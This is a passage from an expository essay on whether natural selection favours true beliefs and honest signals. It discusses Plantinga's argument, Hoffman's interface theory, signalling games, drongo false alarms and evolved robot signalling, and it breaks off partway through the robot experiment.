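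Roche and Sober also ask when observers have good evidence that an animal's belief is false. Suppose a state in a frog's brain often occurs when there is a fly, and occasionally when there is only a pellet. The frog is sometimes wrong if the state means "fly", but always right if it means "fly or pellet". Roche and Sober compare such hypotheses by how well they should predict new observations. They use the Akaike Information Criterion, which scores a fitted model by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the data and subtracting one for each number adjusted to fit. A curve that adjusts fifteen numbers to pass exactly through fifteen points, and so gives the data a probability of one, scores −15. A straight line that adjusts three numbers, counting one for random error, and gives the data a probability of two-thirds scores about −3.4. Because the line scores higher, statisticians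 would expect it to predict new points better, even though it misses some of the old ones.

Roche and Sober apply this to the frog by assuming that a brain state means whatever makes it more likely to occur when other causes are held fixed, without claiming that this is an adequate theory of meaning. The two hypotheses about the frog have the same number of adjustable parameters, so the one that fits the data better is preferred. If flies produce the state much more often than pellets do, the evidence favours "fly", even though some of the frog's beliefs are then false.

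The same method can also count against attributing false beliefs. If the rabbit's alarm follows every rustle, whether or not a fox caused it, then "rustles cause the alarm" will fit the data better than "foxes cause the alarm" and need not be more complicated. On Roche and Sober's assumption, the alarm would then mean that something rustled, which is true. So the absence of a fox in 95 per cent of cases does not alone show that the rabbit's alarms in those cases are false beliefs.

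### McKay and Dennett's survey

McKay and Dennett divided false beliefs into those that arise when the mind's belief-forming system breaks down and those that arise when it works normally. A patient with brain damage who takes his reflection for a stranger shows a breakdown. Someone who reasons well from incomplete information may be wrong although nothing has broken. Most errors of this second kind are side effects that selection has tolerated, but McKay and Dennett asked whether any were themselves adaptive. To qualify, a state had to be a real belief and had to benefit the believer systematically. The benefit also had to come from the false belief itself, and not just from a system that sometimes produces false beliefs. They rejected most of the candidates:

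| Candidate | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Believing a liar | The liar benefits, not the believer |
| Distorted signals from the senses | Other parts of the nervous system adjust how they use the signals |
| Fear on a glass walkway | The frightened person does not believe that she is in danger |
| Biases that avoid costly errors | A cautious policy may be enough |
| Delusions | They may comfort a patient, but comfort is not reproductive success |
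| Belief in gods who punish | No strong evidence that the belief itself makes people cooperate |
| Deceiving oneself to deceive others | No direct evidence that it works |
| Belief in a sham medicine | A side effect of a system that responds to real signs of care |

In one experiment, students who heard that a ghost had recently appeared in the laboratory were less willing to cheat on a computer task. The experimenters did not record whether the students believed in ghosts, so the result may show only that the idea made them uneasy. The political scientist Dominic Johnson replied that religion takes so much time and effort that selection would probably have removed it if it brought no benefits. This is a reason to look for benefits, but they could come from rituals or group membership, whether or not anyone's beliefs are false.

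Only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future or the people one loves, met all the conditions. In one study, 95 per cent of people rated their partner above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. In another, 86 per cent of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggested that such beliefs help couples stay together and care for their children. They also cited a study of men with AIDS in the late 1980s, in which those who most realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than the others. The beliefs do not have to be false to have these effects, since a father who thinks his daughter is exceptional will presumably look after her just as well if he is right.

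### Whether positive illusions are real and useful

Several commentators doubted the evidence. Cokely and Feltz pointed out that most drivers can be better than average, because a few drivers cause most accidents. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one, and nine of the ten do better. Kruger, Chan and Roese accepted that people overrate themselves at easy things, such as using a computer mouse, but cited evidence that they underrate themselves at hard ones, such as programming. Students thought they were more likely than their peers to live past 70 but less likely to live past 100. The psychologist Carol Dweck added that positive illusions are weak or absent in East Asian cultures that emphasise self-criticism.

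Others asked whether positive illusions are beliefs. The philosopher Owen Flanagan thought that many are hopes or confident attitudes. Muhammad Ali's boasts before a fight, for example, may have been meant to unsettle his opponent rather than to report what he believed. The philosopher Keith Frankish suggested a test, similar to changing the stakes for the rabbit, in which people are offered increasing rewards for assessing themselves accurately. If they became more modest as the reward rose, they had probably adopted the flattering view for its benefits without really believing it.

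Later research has answered some of these doubts. Zell and colleagues (2020), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, combined results from more than 950,000 people and found a large overall tendency to rate oneself above average. Cokely and Feltz's point still applies, since a high rating is not always a mistake. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (2019), Dufner and colleagues combined results from almost 127,000 people. Those with inflated views of themselves were on the whole more satisfied and less depressed, and studies that followed people over time also found a benefit. Strangers tended to think well of them, but people who had known them for a long time did not.

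These are benefits to well-being, and McKay and Dennett themselves warned against confusing human happiness with reproductive success. The same confusion affects evidence of harm. Dunning cited a finding that teenage girls who rated their knowledge of birth control highly were more likely to become pregnant within a year, whatever they actually knew. Pregnancy is bad for a girl who did not want a child, but it does not obviously reduce her reproductive success. To show that positive illusions evolved because they were useful, researchers would need evidence that these illusions increased the number of surviving descendants in conditions like those of our ancestors. Neither the AIDS study nor the later research provides this.

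### How many false beliefs unequal costs can support

If missing a danger costs an animal 99 times as much as a false alarm, up to 99 per cent of its alarms can be false before it would do better to ignore them. If each alarm is a belief that danger is present, almost all of those beliefs could be false. This does not extend to the animal's beliefs as a whole, because a bias helps only where one kind of error is worse than the other. A rabbit that runs from a harmless rustle still has to know where its burrow is. It gains nothing by placing the burrow too far to the left, since a mistake to the left is as bad as one to the right. Even when the alarm is false, then, the rabbit relies on several beliefs that unequal costs give it no reason to get wrong. If it takes alarm twenty times in a day, nineteen times wrongly, and each time relies on four true beliefs about paths and burrows, 19 of the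 100 beliefs it uses in running are false.

Unequal costs alone could make most of an animal's beliefs false only if more than half of them were alarms or other judgements where one kind of error does little harm. Nearly all of those judgements would also have to be wrong, and they would have to be beliefs rather than cautious policies. Having so many alarms would also change the costs. A rabbit interrupted once loses a few mouthfuls, but the hundredth interruption in a day may leave it starving. If the cost of a false alarm rises from 1 to 33 while that of a missed fox stays at 99, the threshold for running rises from 1 per cent to 25 per cent, and the rabbit should stop running from rustles that signal a fox only 5 per cent of the time. Unequal costs can therefore make an animal's beliefs mostly false about particular dangers, but they cannot easily do so for most of what it believes. An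 animal whose representations were all false but still guided it well would need a different explanation.

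## Whether useful representations could be false throughout

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues in *Evolution versus Naturalism* that an animal like this is quite possible, and that people who believe in both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, have reason to fear that they are one themselves. He does not object to evolution, which he thinks God could have guided. But if nothing guided it, he argues, we have no good reason to think our faculties are reliable, by which he means that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true.

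### Plantinga's argument

Selection acts on beliefs only through behaviour, so Plantinga asks how the two might be related. To keep us from favouring our own species, he has us imagine creatures much like us on another planet, which evolved without guidance. There are four possibilities:

1. Their beliefs do not cause their behaviour at all.
2. Their beliefs cause behaviour, but only through physical properties such as which neurons fire, and not through their content, which is what the creatures believe.
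3. The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour, but for the worse.
4. The content of their beliefs affects their behaviour for the better.

In the first two cases, selection can't favour true beliefs over false ones, so Plantinga thinks mostly true beliefs would be unlikely. He sets the third aside as very improbable. The fourth is the common-sense view, but he argues that it doesn't guarantee true beliefs either. His example is Paul, a prehistoric hominid who runs away from a tiger. Paul may run because he is afraid of being eaten. But he may instead want to pet the tiger and believe that running away is the best way to do so, or he may take the tiger for the starting signal of a 1,600-metre race. Each false belief, combined with the right desire, gets Paul away from the tiger.

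Plantinga admits that it is harder to see how most of Paul's beliefs could be false, so he suggests a systematic error. Suppose Paul thinks that all the plants and animals around him are witches, and can only think of the tiger as "that striped witch". His belief that the striped witch is hungry would then be false, as would all his other beliefs about plants and animals, yet he would behave as sensibly as anyone else.

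Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable, but offers rough figures. He puts the chance that content affects behaviour at 0.3. If it does, he takes the chance that the creatures' faculties are reliable to be 0.9, and if it does not, 0.2. The overall chance is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

The result depends heavily on how likely content is to affect behaviour. Plantinga remarks in a note that if this is as likely as not, the probability that our faculties are reliable rises to 0.55. He presents this as a minor change, but it makes reliable faculties more likely than not. If content certainly affects behaviour, the probability is 0.9. The argument therefore relies mainly on the possibility that content does not affect behaviour, and much less on the example of Paul.

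Plantinga argues that believing in both naturalism and evolution is self-defeating. Suppose you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner hates technology and makes some of his instruments unreliable. You would stop trusting it, even though you could not say how likely it is to be wrong. Plantinga thinks naturalists who follow his argument should likewise stop trusting their own minds, even if they cannot estimate how likely their faculties are to be reliable. They cannot ask scientists to test those faculties, because they would need them to understand the results. And since the same faculties led them to believe in naturalism and evolution, they have reason to doubt that belief as well.

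### How content depends on behaviour

In support of the second possibility, Plantinga says that a brain state would have moved the same muscles even if its content had been different. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, reply that this treats content as a label that could be stuck on any brain state. If someone swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator, the key now marked "4" still enters a 3, because what a key stands for depends on how it connects to the rest of the machine. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Law, in which a state combined with thirst regularly makes a creature walk five miles south. That state may well be the belief that there is water five miles south, but it is unlikely to be the belief that the water is five miles north. Natural selection that favors the walk then also favors a belief with suitable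 content, whatever exactly moves the muscles.

In another version of the argument, Plantinga accepts that a brain state fixes its own content. But he says the state will have the same effects whether that content is true or false, so the chance that it is true is about one half. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three-quarters are true would then be less than 10⁻⁵⁸. Boudry and Vlerick agree that the state will move the muscles in the same way whether its content is true or false, but not that the effects on survival will be the same. A hominid who believes that a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not it is, but it will feed him only if he is right. The beliefs that helped his ancestors are therefore more likely than not to be true. The tiny figure also assumes that beliefs are independent, which is unrealistic because beliefs that come from the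 same pair of eyes tend to be right or wrong together.

Plantinga also points out that many organisms survive without any beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick answer that many animals survive without wings too, but that defective wings still harm a bird. Once a lineage depends on beliefs to guide its actions, false beliefs can do harm, even if its distant ancestors had no beliefs.

This also makes Paul's odd beliefs less plausible. Each one leads him to the right action when he meets the tiger, but he has to use the same beliefs in many other situations. If he thought that running away was the way to pet things, he would run from his own children whenever he felt affectionate. If he thought the tiger was the starting signal for a 1,600-metre race, he would stop after 1,600 metres even if the tiger was still chasing him.

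The witches are a better example, because the error is the same in every belief and never affects what Paul does. But he still distinguishes tigers from trees and hungry tigers from sleeping ones. His beliefs vary with the facts in every respect that matters to him, although strictly speaking they are all false. An interpretationist could also ask what makes it true that Paul believes in witches, if the belief changes nothing he does. If the belief did affect what he does, it could harm him. For example, he would starve if he refused to eat witches.

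Boudry and Vlerick reply to the charge of self-defeat that people can discover their own mistakes even with imperfect faculties. They compare predictions with observations, build instruments and check one another's work. The theory of evolution came out of a long process of this kind, and it contradicts the intuition that each species has a fixed essence. Boudry and Vlerick call it a fallacy to assume that knowledge must collapse if its foundations are at all insecure. Their reply is convincing if our faculties are only somewhat unreliable. But if our faculties were no better than chance, our checks would be no better either, because they depend on the same faculties. The reply therefore needs a separate reason to expect everyday beliefs to be fairly accurate.

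### Everyday beliefs, gods and morals

Wilkins and Griffiths try to supply one in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*. They call an argument a "Milvian bridge" if it links the truth of beliefs to the success of believers. The name comes from the battle in 312 that Constantine won, according to tradition, because his Christian beliefs were true.

Wilkins and Griffiths first reject the contrast between selection for truth and selection for fitness. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a leg. Selection might have favoured this signal because it is silent, and so doesn't attract predators, or because it works in noisy places. The second explanation is probably right, since these frogs tend to live by fast-running streams. But it would make no sense to ask whether selection favoured the signal for working in noisy places or for raising fitness, since working in noisy places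 is how it raises fitness. Similarly, Wilkins and Griffiths think beliefs raise fitness by being true. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, so selection would have reduced the brain if it brought no benefit. They find it hard to see what the basic benefit could be other than tracking the truth.

They define an animal as tracking truth as well as possible if it obtains as much relevant truth as its resources allow and tolerates no more error than it needs to. This definition allows for mental shortcuts, and for false alarms where some errors do more harm than others. It also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds, because it sets no minimum amount of truth. An animal with very limited resources might satisfy it with mostly false beliefs.

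They extend the argument to science indirectly. True beliefs about quantum particles didn't help our ancestors have more children, but people can use their everyday faculties to assess scientific methods and the evidence for scientific claims.

Religious beliefs are different, because two evolutionary explanations of them work equally well whether or not there are any gods. According to one leading explanation, belief in a god evolved because it is a hard-to-fake sign of commitment to a community. According to another, people readily see agents behind natural events because failing to notice a real agent used to be dangerous. Neither explanation shows that religious beliefs are false or affects any independent reasons for holding them. Wilkins and Griffiths make a similar point about morality, citing Darwin's remark that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred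 duty to kill their brothers. If there are moral facts that do not depend on us, selection gives us no reason to expect that we have found them. Philosophers can avoid this conclusion if they think moral judgements express commitments to norms rather than describe facts.

### Perception as an interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues doubt that the argument works even for seeing a table. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) compare perception to a computer desktop. The icons help us use the machine, but their colours, shapes and positions generally don't resemble anything in its hardware or software. Hiding those details saves time and energy. On Hoffman's interface theory of perception, what we see guides our actions in much the same way. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, warn against concluding that the world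 itself has three dimensions, or contains coloured objects, just because we perceive it that way.

Prakash and colleagues, who include Hoffman, support the theory with a game. Two animals take turns choosing among territories, which they perceive only through the sensation each one gives them. Both know how common the possible states of the world are, how likely each state is to produce each sensation, and what each state is worth to them. An animal using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state behind each sensation and chooses the territory whose most probable state is worth most. An animal using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the worth of all the states that could have produced each sensation, weighted by their probabilities given that sensation, and chooses the territory with the highest average.

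In their numerical example, the states are a rare food worth 20 and two common foods worth 4 and 3. After the first sensation, the most probable food is the one worth 4. After the second, it is the one worth 3, but there is also a one-in-five chance of the food worth 20. The Truth animal chooses the first sensation and gains 5 on average, while the Fitness-only animal chooses the second and gains 6.6 on average.

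The theorem generalises this. Suppose there are *n* possible sensations, and we consider all possible payoffs and all possible frequencies of the states. Then the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so drives it to extinction in a very large population, is at least

(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1).

This is one-third for four sensations and 98 per cent for 101. Part of the proof is that Fitness-only picks the highest average payoff by definition, so Truth's favourite can never have a higher one. The probability comes from estimating how often the two strategies have the same favourite. For this estimate, Prakash and colleagues treat the two favourites as unrelated and allow the payoff to jump to any value when the state changes slightly. In nature, similar amounts of food or water usually have similar payoffs. The most probable state is then often a fair guide to the average payoff,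 so the strategies probably agree more often than the formula assumes.

A more serious problem is that the theorem does not compare accurate representations with inaccurate ones. Both animals have the same sensations, and Fitness-only also needs correct probabilities for the states of the world. The Truth animal loses because it acts on its best guess and ignores what it knows about the other possibilities. It would have chosen better if it had acted on the true belief that there was a one-in-five chance of the rich food, as the rabbit did when it ran from a small chance of a fox. The abstract of the published *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* makes the result conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. Prakash and colleagues conclude that we should give up this assumption, but the theorem shows only that an animal making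 such inferences should not rely on the most probable state alone.

### A lizard with two needs

To see whether selection favours accurate senses, we have to compare different senses. Suppose a lizard buries its eggs in soil that has six equally common levels of wetness. The eggs shrivel if the soil is too dry and drown if it is too wet, so the six levels, from driest to wettest, are worth 0, 4, 10, 10, 4 and 0. The lizard can have only three sensations, each covering two levels. It comes across two random patches of soil and chooses the one that gives it the better sensation.

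If the lizard's sense is tuned to payoff, it registers wetness levels 3 and 4 as good, 2 and 5 as fair, and 1 and 6 as bad, and the lizard earns an average of 62 points over nine choices. If the sense is tuned to wetness, it registers levels 1 and 2 as dry, 3 and 4 as damp, and 5 and 6 as wet, and the lizard earns only 58. As the interface theory predicts, the lizard does better with the sense that gives the same sensation for soil that is too dry and soil that is too wet.

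Now suppose the lizard also digs for grubs, which are more common in wetter soil but become scarcer once the soil is waterlogged. For finding grubs, the six levels are worth 0, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 6. The lizard knows which need it is serving and can prefer different sensations for each, but it has to use the same sense for both.

| Levels that share a sensation | Eggs | Grubs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
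| Tuned to eggs: 3 and 4, 2 and 5, 1 and 6 | 62 | 51 | 113 |
| Tuned to grubs: 4 and 5, 3 and 6, 1 and 2 | 52 | 61 | 113 |
| Tuned to wetness: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6 | 58 | 59 | 117 |

Each specialised sense is best at its own task, but the sense tuned to wetness has the highest total for both tasks, beating all fourteen other ways of sorting the six levels into pairs. Levels 2 and 5 are worth the same for eggs, so a lizard that only lays eggs loses nothing by confusing them. But they are worth 2 and 10 for grubs, so a lizard that also needs grubs can lose a lot. Neighbouring levels are worth fairly similar amounts for both needs, so a sense that confuses only neighbours never does very badly.

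The result depends on two conditions. If choices about eggs mattered more than twice as much as choices about grubs, the sense tuned to eggs would do best again. And if the lizard could switch senses as its needs changed, it would get 62 for eggs and 61 for grubs, which is better than it can do with any single sense.

### Simulations with many tasks

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea by simulating evolution. They gave each of 1,000 agents a random sense that showed each of eleven amounts of a resource as red or green. The agents made 100 choices in each generation, and those that gained more had more offspring, with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues called a sense "veridical" if it preserved the order of the amounts, so that every amount of one colour was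 larger than every amount of the other. They left out payoffs that only rise or only fall with the amount, because a sense tuned to such a payoff is automatically veridical.

With a single payoff curve, a veridical sense was the most common one after 1,500 generations in only 8 per cent of simulations, mostly ones where the payoff happened to be higher at one end. This largely agrees with the earlier simulations by Hoffman's group. The share rose to 12 per cent with five curves, over half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

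Selection can favour veridical senses even when animals have only a few tasks, if those tasks are different enough. In another set of simulations, each agent had two tasks, with payoff curves less sharply peaked than before. When the two curves were almost identical, veridical senses won in about 10 per cent of simulations. They won in 91 per cent when the curves overlapped by about half, and in all of them when the curves overlapped by about a tenth.

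Martínez had already argued in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) that Hoffman's argument works only on an extremely impoverished picture. Berke and colleagues knew of only one other earlier paper that considered several payoff functions, and they say both papers did so from rather different perspectives.

According to Berke and colleagues, Hoffman and Singh accepted in 2012 that organisms may have more than one payoff function, but saw "no principled reason why" more of them would make perception veridical, and left the question open until detailed models were developed. Prakash and colleagues, from Hoffman's group, later considered payoffs that change over time. They argued that the theorem still holds, because at any moment both strategies face the same payoffs. This is a good defence of choosing by average payoff, but it does not address which sense will evolve. The agents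 in Berke and colleagues' simulations also choose by average payoff, so a veridical sense can be the best one to have even if the fitness-only strategy is the best way to choose.

Like the lizard, these agents could not change their sense to suit the task. Berke and colleagues defend this assumption with visual illusions, such as two equal lines that can still look unequal after you have measured them. Whether goals and knowledge can change what people see is still controversial, and they present their conclusion as conditional on the answer. They also accept that the interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle that may use its ball of dung for only one purpose.

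Preserving order is a modest kind of accuracy, because an agent with two colours can tell only that one amount is larger than another, and red need not resemble a large amount in any way. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts that perception is an interface but argues that it can represent relations truthfully and that evolution should favour this. Such truths are enough for the question of whether beliefs are mostly true. If the lizard believes that one patch is wetter than another, and it is, the belief is true however wetness feels to the lizard. But the simulations cannot show whether space and time are real, because they are built on the assumption that the world contains a quantity with a real order.

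### When variety of use favours accuracy

Selection therefore favours accuracy when an animal has to use one representation for several purposes, different states of the world are valuable for different purposes, and no single purpose outweighs the rest. Beliefs about where things are, how large they are and what they are made of usually meet these conditions. A person might use the same belief about a branch to build a fire, fight off a dog or mend a fence, and an error that helped with one would probably make the others harder.

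The condition also explains why the argument is weaker elsewhere. If a belief about a god serves mainly to show loyalty to a group, no second use exposes the error. The same is true of the part of Paul's beliefs that classes every tiger as a witch, since he never uses it. Even a belief with many uses has to be accurate only about the differences that matter to those uses. The lizard's best sense cannot distinguish level 1 from level 2, so a lizard that took all dry soil to be completely dry would often be wrong but would choose just as well.

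## How honest signals must be to survive selection

Dennett thought that a capacity for false communication would be worthless to a species, and that communication could spread only if it mostly transmitted true beliefs. Some birds, however, give alarm calls when there is no danger and steal the food that other animals drop as they flee. These calls don't benefit any species as a whole, but they feed the caller, and selection acts mostly on differences between individuals. The stolen food explains why a bird gives false alarms, but we still need to explain why other animals keep responding to them.

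### How a signal gets its meaning

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a two-player game, and Brian Skyrms later studied how such games evolve. The sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. In the basic version described in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, each state has exactly one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver performs it and 0 if not. The signals have no meaning at the start.

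Suppose a bird sees either a hawk or a snake, equally often, and can either whistle or chirp. Its companions should hide in a bush from a hawk and fly up from a snake. If senders whistle for hawks and chirp for snakes, and receivers hide at a whistle and fly up at a chirp, everyone scores 1 every time. They would do just as well with the two calls swapped. Either system can arise without anyone agreeing to it. If birds start out calling at random, chance will make whistles slightly more common for one danger, say hawks. Receivers that hide at a whistle then do slightly better than others, and as they spread, senders that whistle only for hawks do better too. The whistle comes to mean "hawk" because senders give it for hawks and receivers respond by hiding, as they should from a hawk.

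Now suppose all the senders start whistling for snakes and chirping for hawks. At first every call is false and every receiver does the wrong thing. But a receiver that reversed its responses would be right every time, so selection would soon favour reversing them, and the whistle would then mean "snake". A signal that is always false carries as much information as one that is always true. The least useful signal in this game is one that is right half the time, because the receiver could do equally well by guessing.

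Dennett is therefore right about this game. Whichever way calls and dangers are correlated, receivers will come to respond in the way that is right more often than not, and the calls will count as mostly true. But this depends on the two states being equally common and the two mistakes equally bad.

### When a receiver should listen

Alarm calls are different, because ignoring a true alarm is much worse than fleeing from a false one. Suppose that fleeing is worth 50 to the receiver when the alarm is true and costs 1 when it is false. If a proportion *q* of alarms are true, the receiver should flee when

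50*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, when *q* > 1/51.

The rabbit's threshold for responding to a rustle also applies to alarm calls, so heeding them can benefit the listener even if 95 per cent are false.

The alarms must still carry information. If a predator is near at one moment in 1,000, danger is fifty times more likely than usual after an alarm that is true one time in twenty. If the caller cried out at random, only one alarm in 1,000 would be true, and an animal that fled from all of them would gain 50 from the true alarm and lose 999 from the false ones. Listening benefits an animal when the chance of danger is above 1 in 51 after an alarm and below it otherwise, and both conditions can hold even if most alarms are false.

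In *Biosemantics* (1989), the philosopher Ruth Millikan gave an answer to the objection that these alarms are not really false because the call may mean only that there might be a predator about, which is true every time. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the occasions when there was danger explain why beavers still respond to the slap. Millikan concluded that the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Like sperm, the slap can have a function that it seldom performs. She thought it conceivable that the mechanisms behind human belief also produce true beliefs only just often enough to have been worth having.

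On the weaker reading, the call means only that there may be a predator about. Every alarm is then true, and a careful sentinel is no more accurate than one that calls at falling leaves. Explaining why receivers prefer the careful sentinel requires the stronger reading, that there is a predator about, because on that reading the other sentinel is often wrong.

The receiver's condition applies to all the signals that a receiver cannot tell apart, whoever sends them. An anglerfish's lure looks like a small wriggling animal, and the signal is false every time. The lure never comes to mean "anglerfish", because most small wriggling things that a fish meets are food, and the fish cannot tell them from the lure. One sender's signals can therefore all be false, as long as enough of the matching signals from others are true.

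### Information or manipulation

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that an animal signal evolves because it changes the receiver's behaviour to the sender's advantage, as an advertisement does. Accurate information is only one way to achieve this, so they concluded that we should not expect signals to inform at all. In a second paper, in 1984, they gave more weight to receivers, which evolve resistance to persuasion and so lead senders to signal more loudly and more often. Where sender and receiver both gain, they expected signals to become quiet and take little effort to produce.

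This explains well why senders signal, but a response that harmed receivers on average would still tend to disappear, and senders could then no longer use the signal to manipulate anyone. The anglerfish can exploit a small fish's appetite only because that appetite usually leads the small fish to food.

How much information survives depends partly on how far the sender and receiver want the same thing. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) studied games with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, in which payoffs depended only on the state and the act. They generated the payoffs at random and measured common interest by how similarly the sender and receiver ranked the acts in each state. At each level of common interest, they searched 1,500 games for a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in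 which the receiver's acts varied with the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest.

A few games had an informative equilibrium even when the players ranked the acts in exactly opposite orders. In an example built on this pattern, the receiver's acts carried 0.67 bits of information about the state, where perfect signalling would give 1.58. (One bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin.) The sender keeps its signals ambiguous so that the receiver won't risk the act it would prefer if it were sure of the state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found some of these equilibria very fragile, because one player could switch to an uninformative strategy without losing anything.

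A conflict of interest often makes signals vague without making them false. A game in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* has two states in which the players prefer different acts. If the receiver knows which of the two it is in, it can choose an act worth 10 to itself and 2 to the sender. If it knows only that it is in one of them, guessing is worth 5 to it on average, so it takes a safe act worth 8 to itself and 10 to the sender. The sender therefore uses one signal for both states. The signal is true whenever the sender uses it, but the receiver can't learn from it which of the two states it is in.

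### Costs, punishment and half-honest chicks

The burden of producing a signal can also keep it informative. *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* traces this idea to the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which Alan Grafen later refined. On this view, a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because a weak bird could not sustain one.

Suppose food is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 4 to a full one, and parents feed every chick that calls. If a chick loses 5 by calling, because it tires itself or attracts predators, a hungry chick gains 5 overall and a full one loses 1, so only hungry chicks call. Parents could get the same result when calling does no harm by pecking any chick that turned out to be full, if a peck did 5 worth of harm. Honest chicks would then lose nothing. Signals can stay honest as long as lying does the liar more harm than good, even if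 honest signalling does little harm. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) and *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) both defend this view against the handicap principle, and the 2022 paper tested the rival explanations in experiments with people.

If calling costs only 1 and there are no pecks, a full chick gains 3 from any call that its parents answer, so the calls cannot stay fully honest. They need not become useless either. Suppose that a chick is hungry one time in five, and that feeding it brings the parents 3 if it is hungry and costs them 1 if it is full. Without any calls, feeding would not pay. There is an equilibrium in which hungry chicks always call, full chicks call three times in four, and parents answer one call in four at random:

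| In 100 visits to the nest | Hungry chick | Full chick |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 80 |
| Calls | 20 | 60 |
| Parents' gain or loss if they answered every call | +60 | −60 |
| Chick's average gain from calling | 1.5 | 0 |

No parent or chick can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and three-quarters of the calls are false. The calls still carry some information, since a silent chick is certainly full and a calling one is slightly more likely to be hungry than the average chick. The arrangement can persist even though the parents gain nothing on average from answering. If they answered fewer calls, lying would no longer be worth the effort, full chicks would call less, and the remaining calls would be worth answering again.

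Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger analysed partly honest equilibria of this kind in *Between Cheap and Costly Signals* (2013). In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015), Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in a game by the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which one animal decides whether to give up something that another may need more. When evolution could lead to either partly honest signals or fully honest, costly ones, it was far more likely to produce the partly honest ones. This does not mean that most signals in the simulations were false, because the share of true signals depends on the payoffs. In the nest, that share would fall to a half if wasting food on a full chick harmed the parents as much as feeding a hungry one helped them.

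### The drongo's false alarms

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gets some of its food by giving false alarms. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. The drongos spent over a quarter of their time following other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers. When a drongo saw a predator, it gave a true alarm and the other animals fled to cover. When one of these animals found a large piece of food, the drongo sometimes gave a false alarm and took the food. Stolen food made up 23 per cent of the drongos' diet by weight. About half of the thefts involved a false alarm, according to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, which reported on earlier work by Flower.

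A drongo that always used the same call would soon be limited by the receiver's condition. Flower and colleagues played 22 babblers three recorded alarms each, twenty minutes apart. The birds went back to feeding sooner after the third alarm if all three were the same, but not if the third was a different type. Each drongo has between 9 and 32 types of alarm. Researchers recorded 51 types in false alarms, and 45 of these were imitations of other species.

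Wild drongos take advantage of this. Flower and colleagues saw drongos try again to rob the same target 151 times, and the drongos changed their call about three-quarters of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failed attempt, when a new call worked more often than the old one. The drongo's imitations resemble the anglerfish's lure, since a babbler that hears a starling's alarm may be hearing a real starling. If starlings give 90 true alarms and a drongo adds ten imitations, all of them false, nine-tenths of the alarms the babbler hears are still true.

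Babblers also benefit from drongos. *Singing for Your Supper* (Radford, Bell and colleagues, 2010) compared how babblers foraged in the two minutes before and after a drongo perched above them. With the drongo on watch, they looked up less, spread out more and caught more food. A recording of the quiet call that a perched drongo makes every few seconds had the same effect, although babblers respond more strongly to sentinels of their own species. Radford and colleagues suggest that drongos may first have made this call to manipulate babblers, since babblers that find more food are more worth robbing. They also suggest that the relationship may now be becoming mutually beneficial.

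These studies do not establish whether most drongo alarms are true, but the babblers' behaviour does not depend on most of them being true. Losing a large insect is worse than losing a few seconds, so suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm instead of 1. If a true alarm is still worth 50, babblers should still listen as long as more than one alarm in six is true.

Some receivers protect themselves by checking who is calling. Siberian jays live in groups, and neighbours sometimes intrude and give false warnings to get at their food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays. The jays fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller had once belonged to their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. A jay can therefore ignore a group of callers that mostly lie and still respond to others. Evidence of false alarms within a species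 is sometimes less clear. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (2023) found more apparently false alarms when competition for food was high, but the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress.

### Robots that evolved to signal

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which small simulated robots evolved signals from scratch. The robots moved on tracks in a square arena, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. It gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, which the others could see, without losing points for doing so. But a robot that drew others to the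 food risked losing its place there, because only eight of the ten robots in a colony could fit around it.

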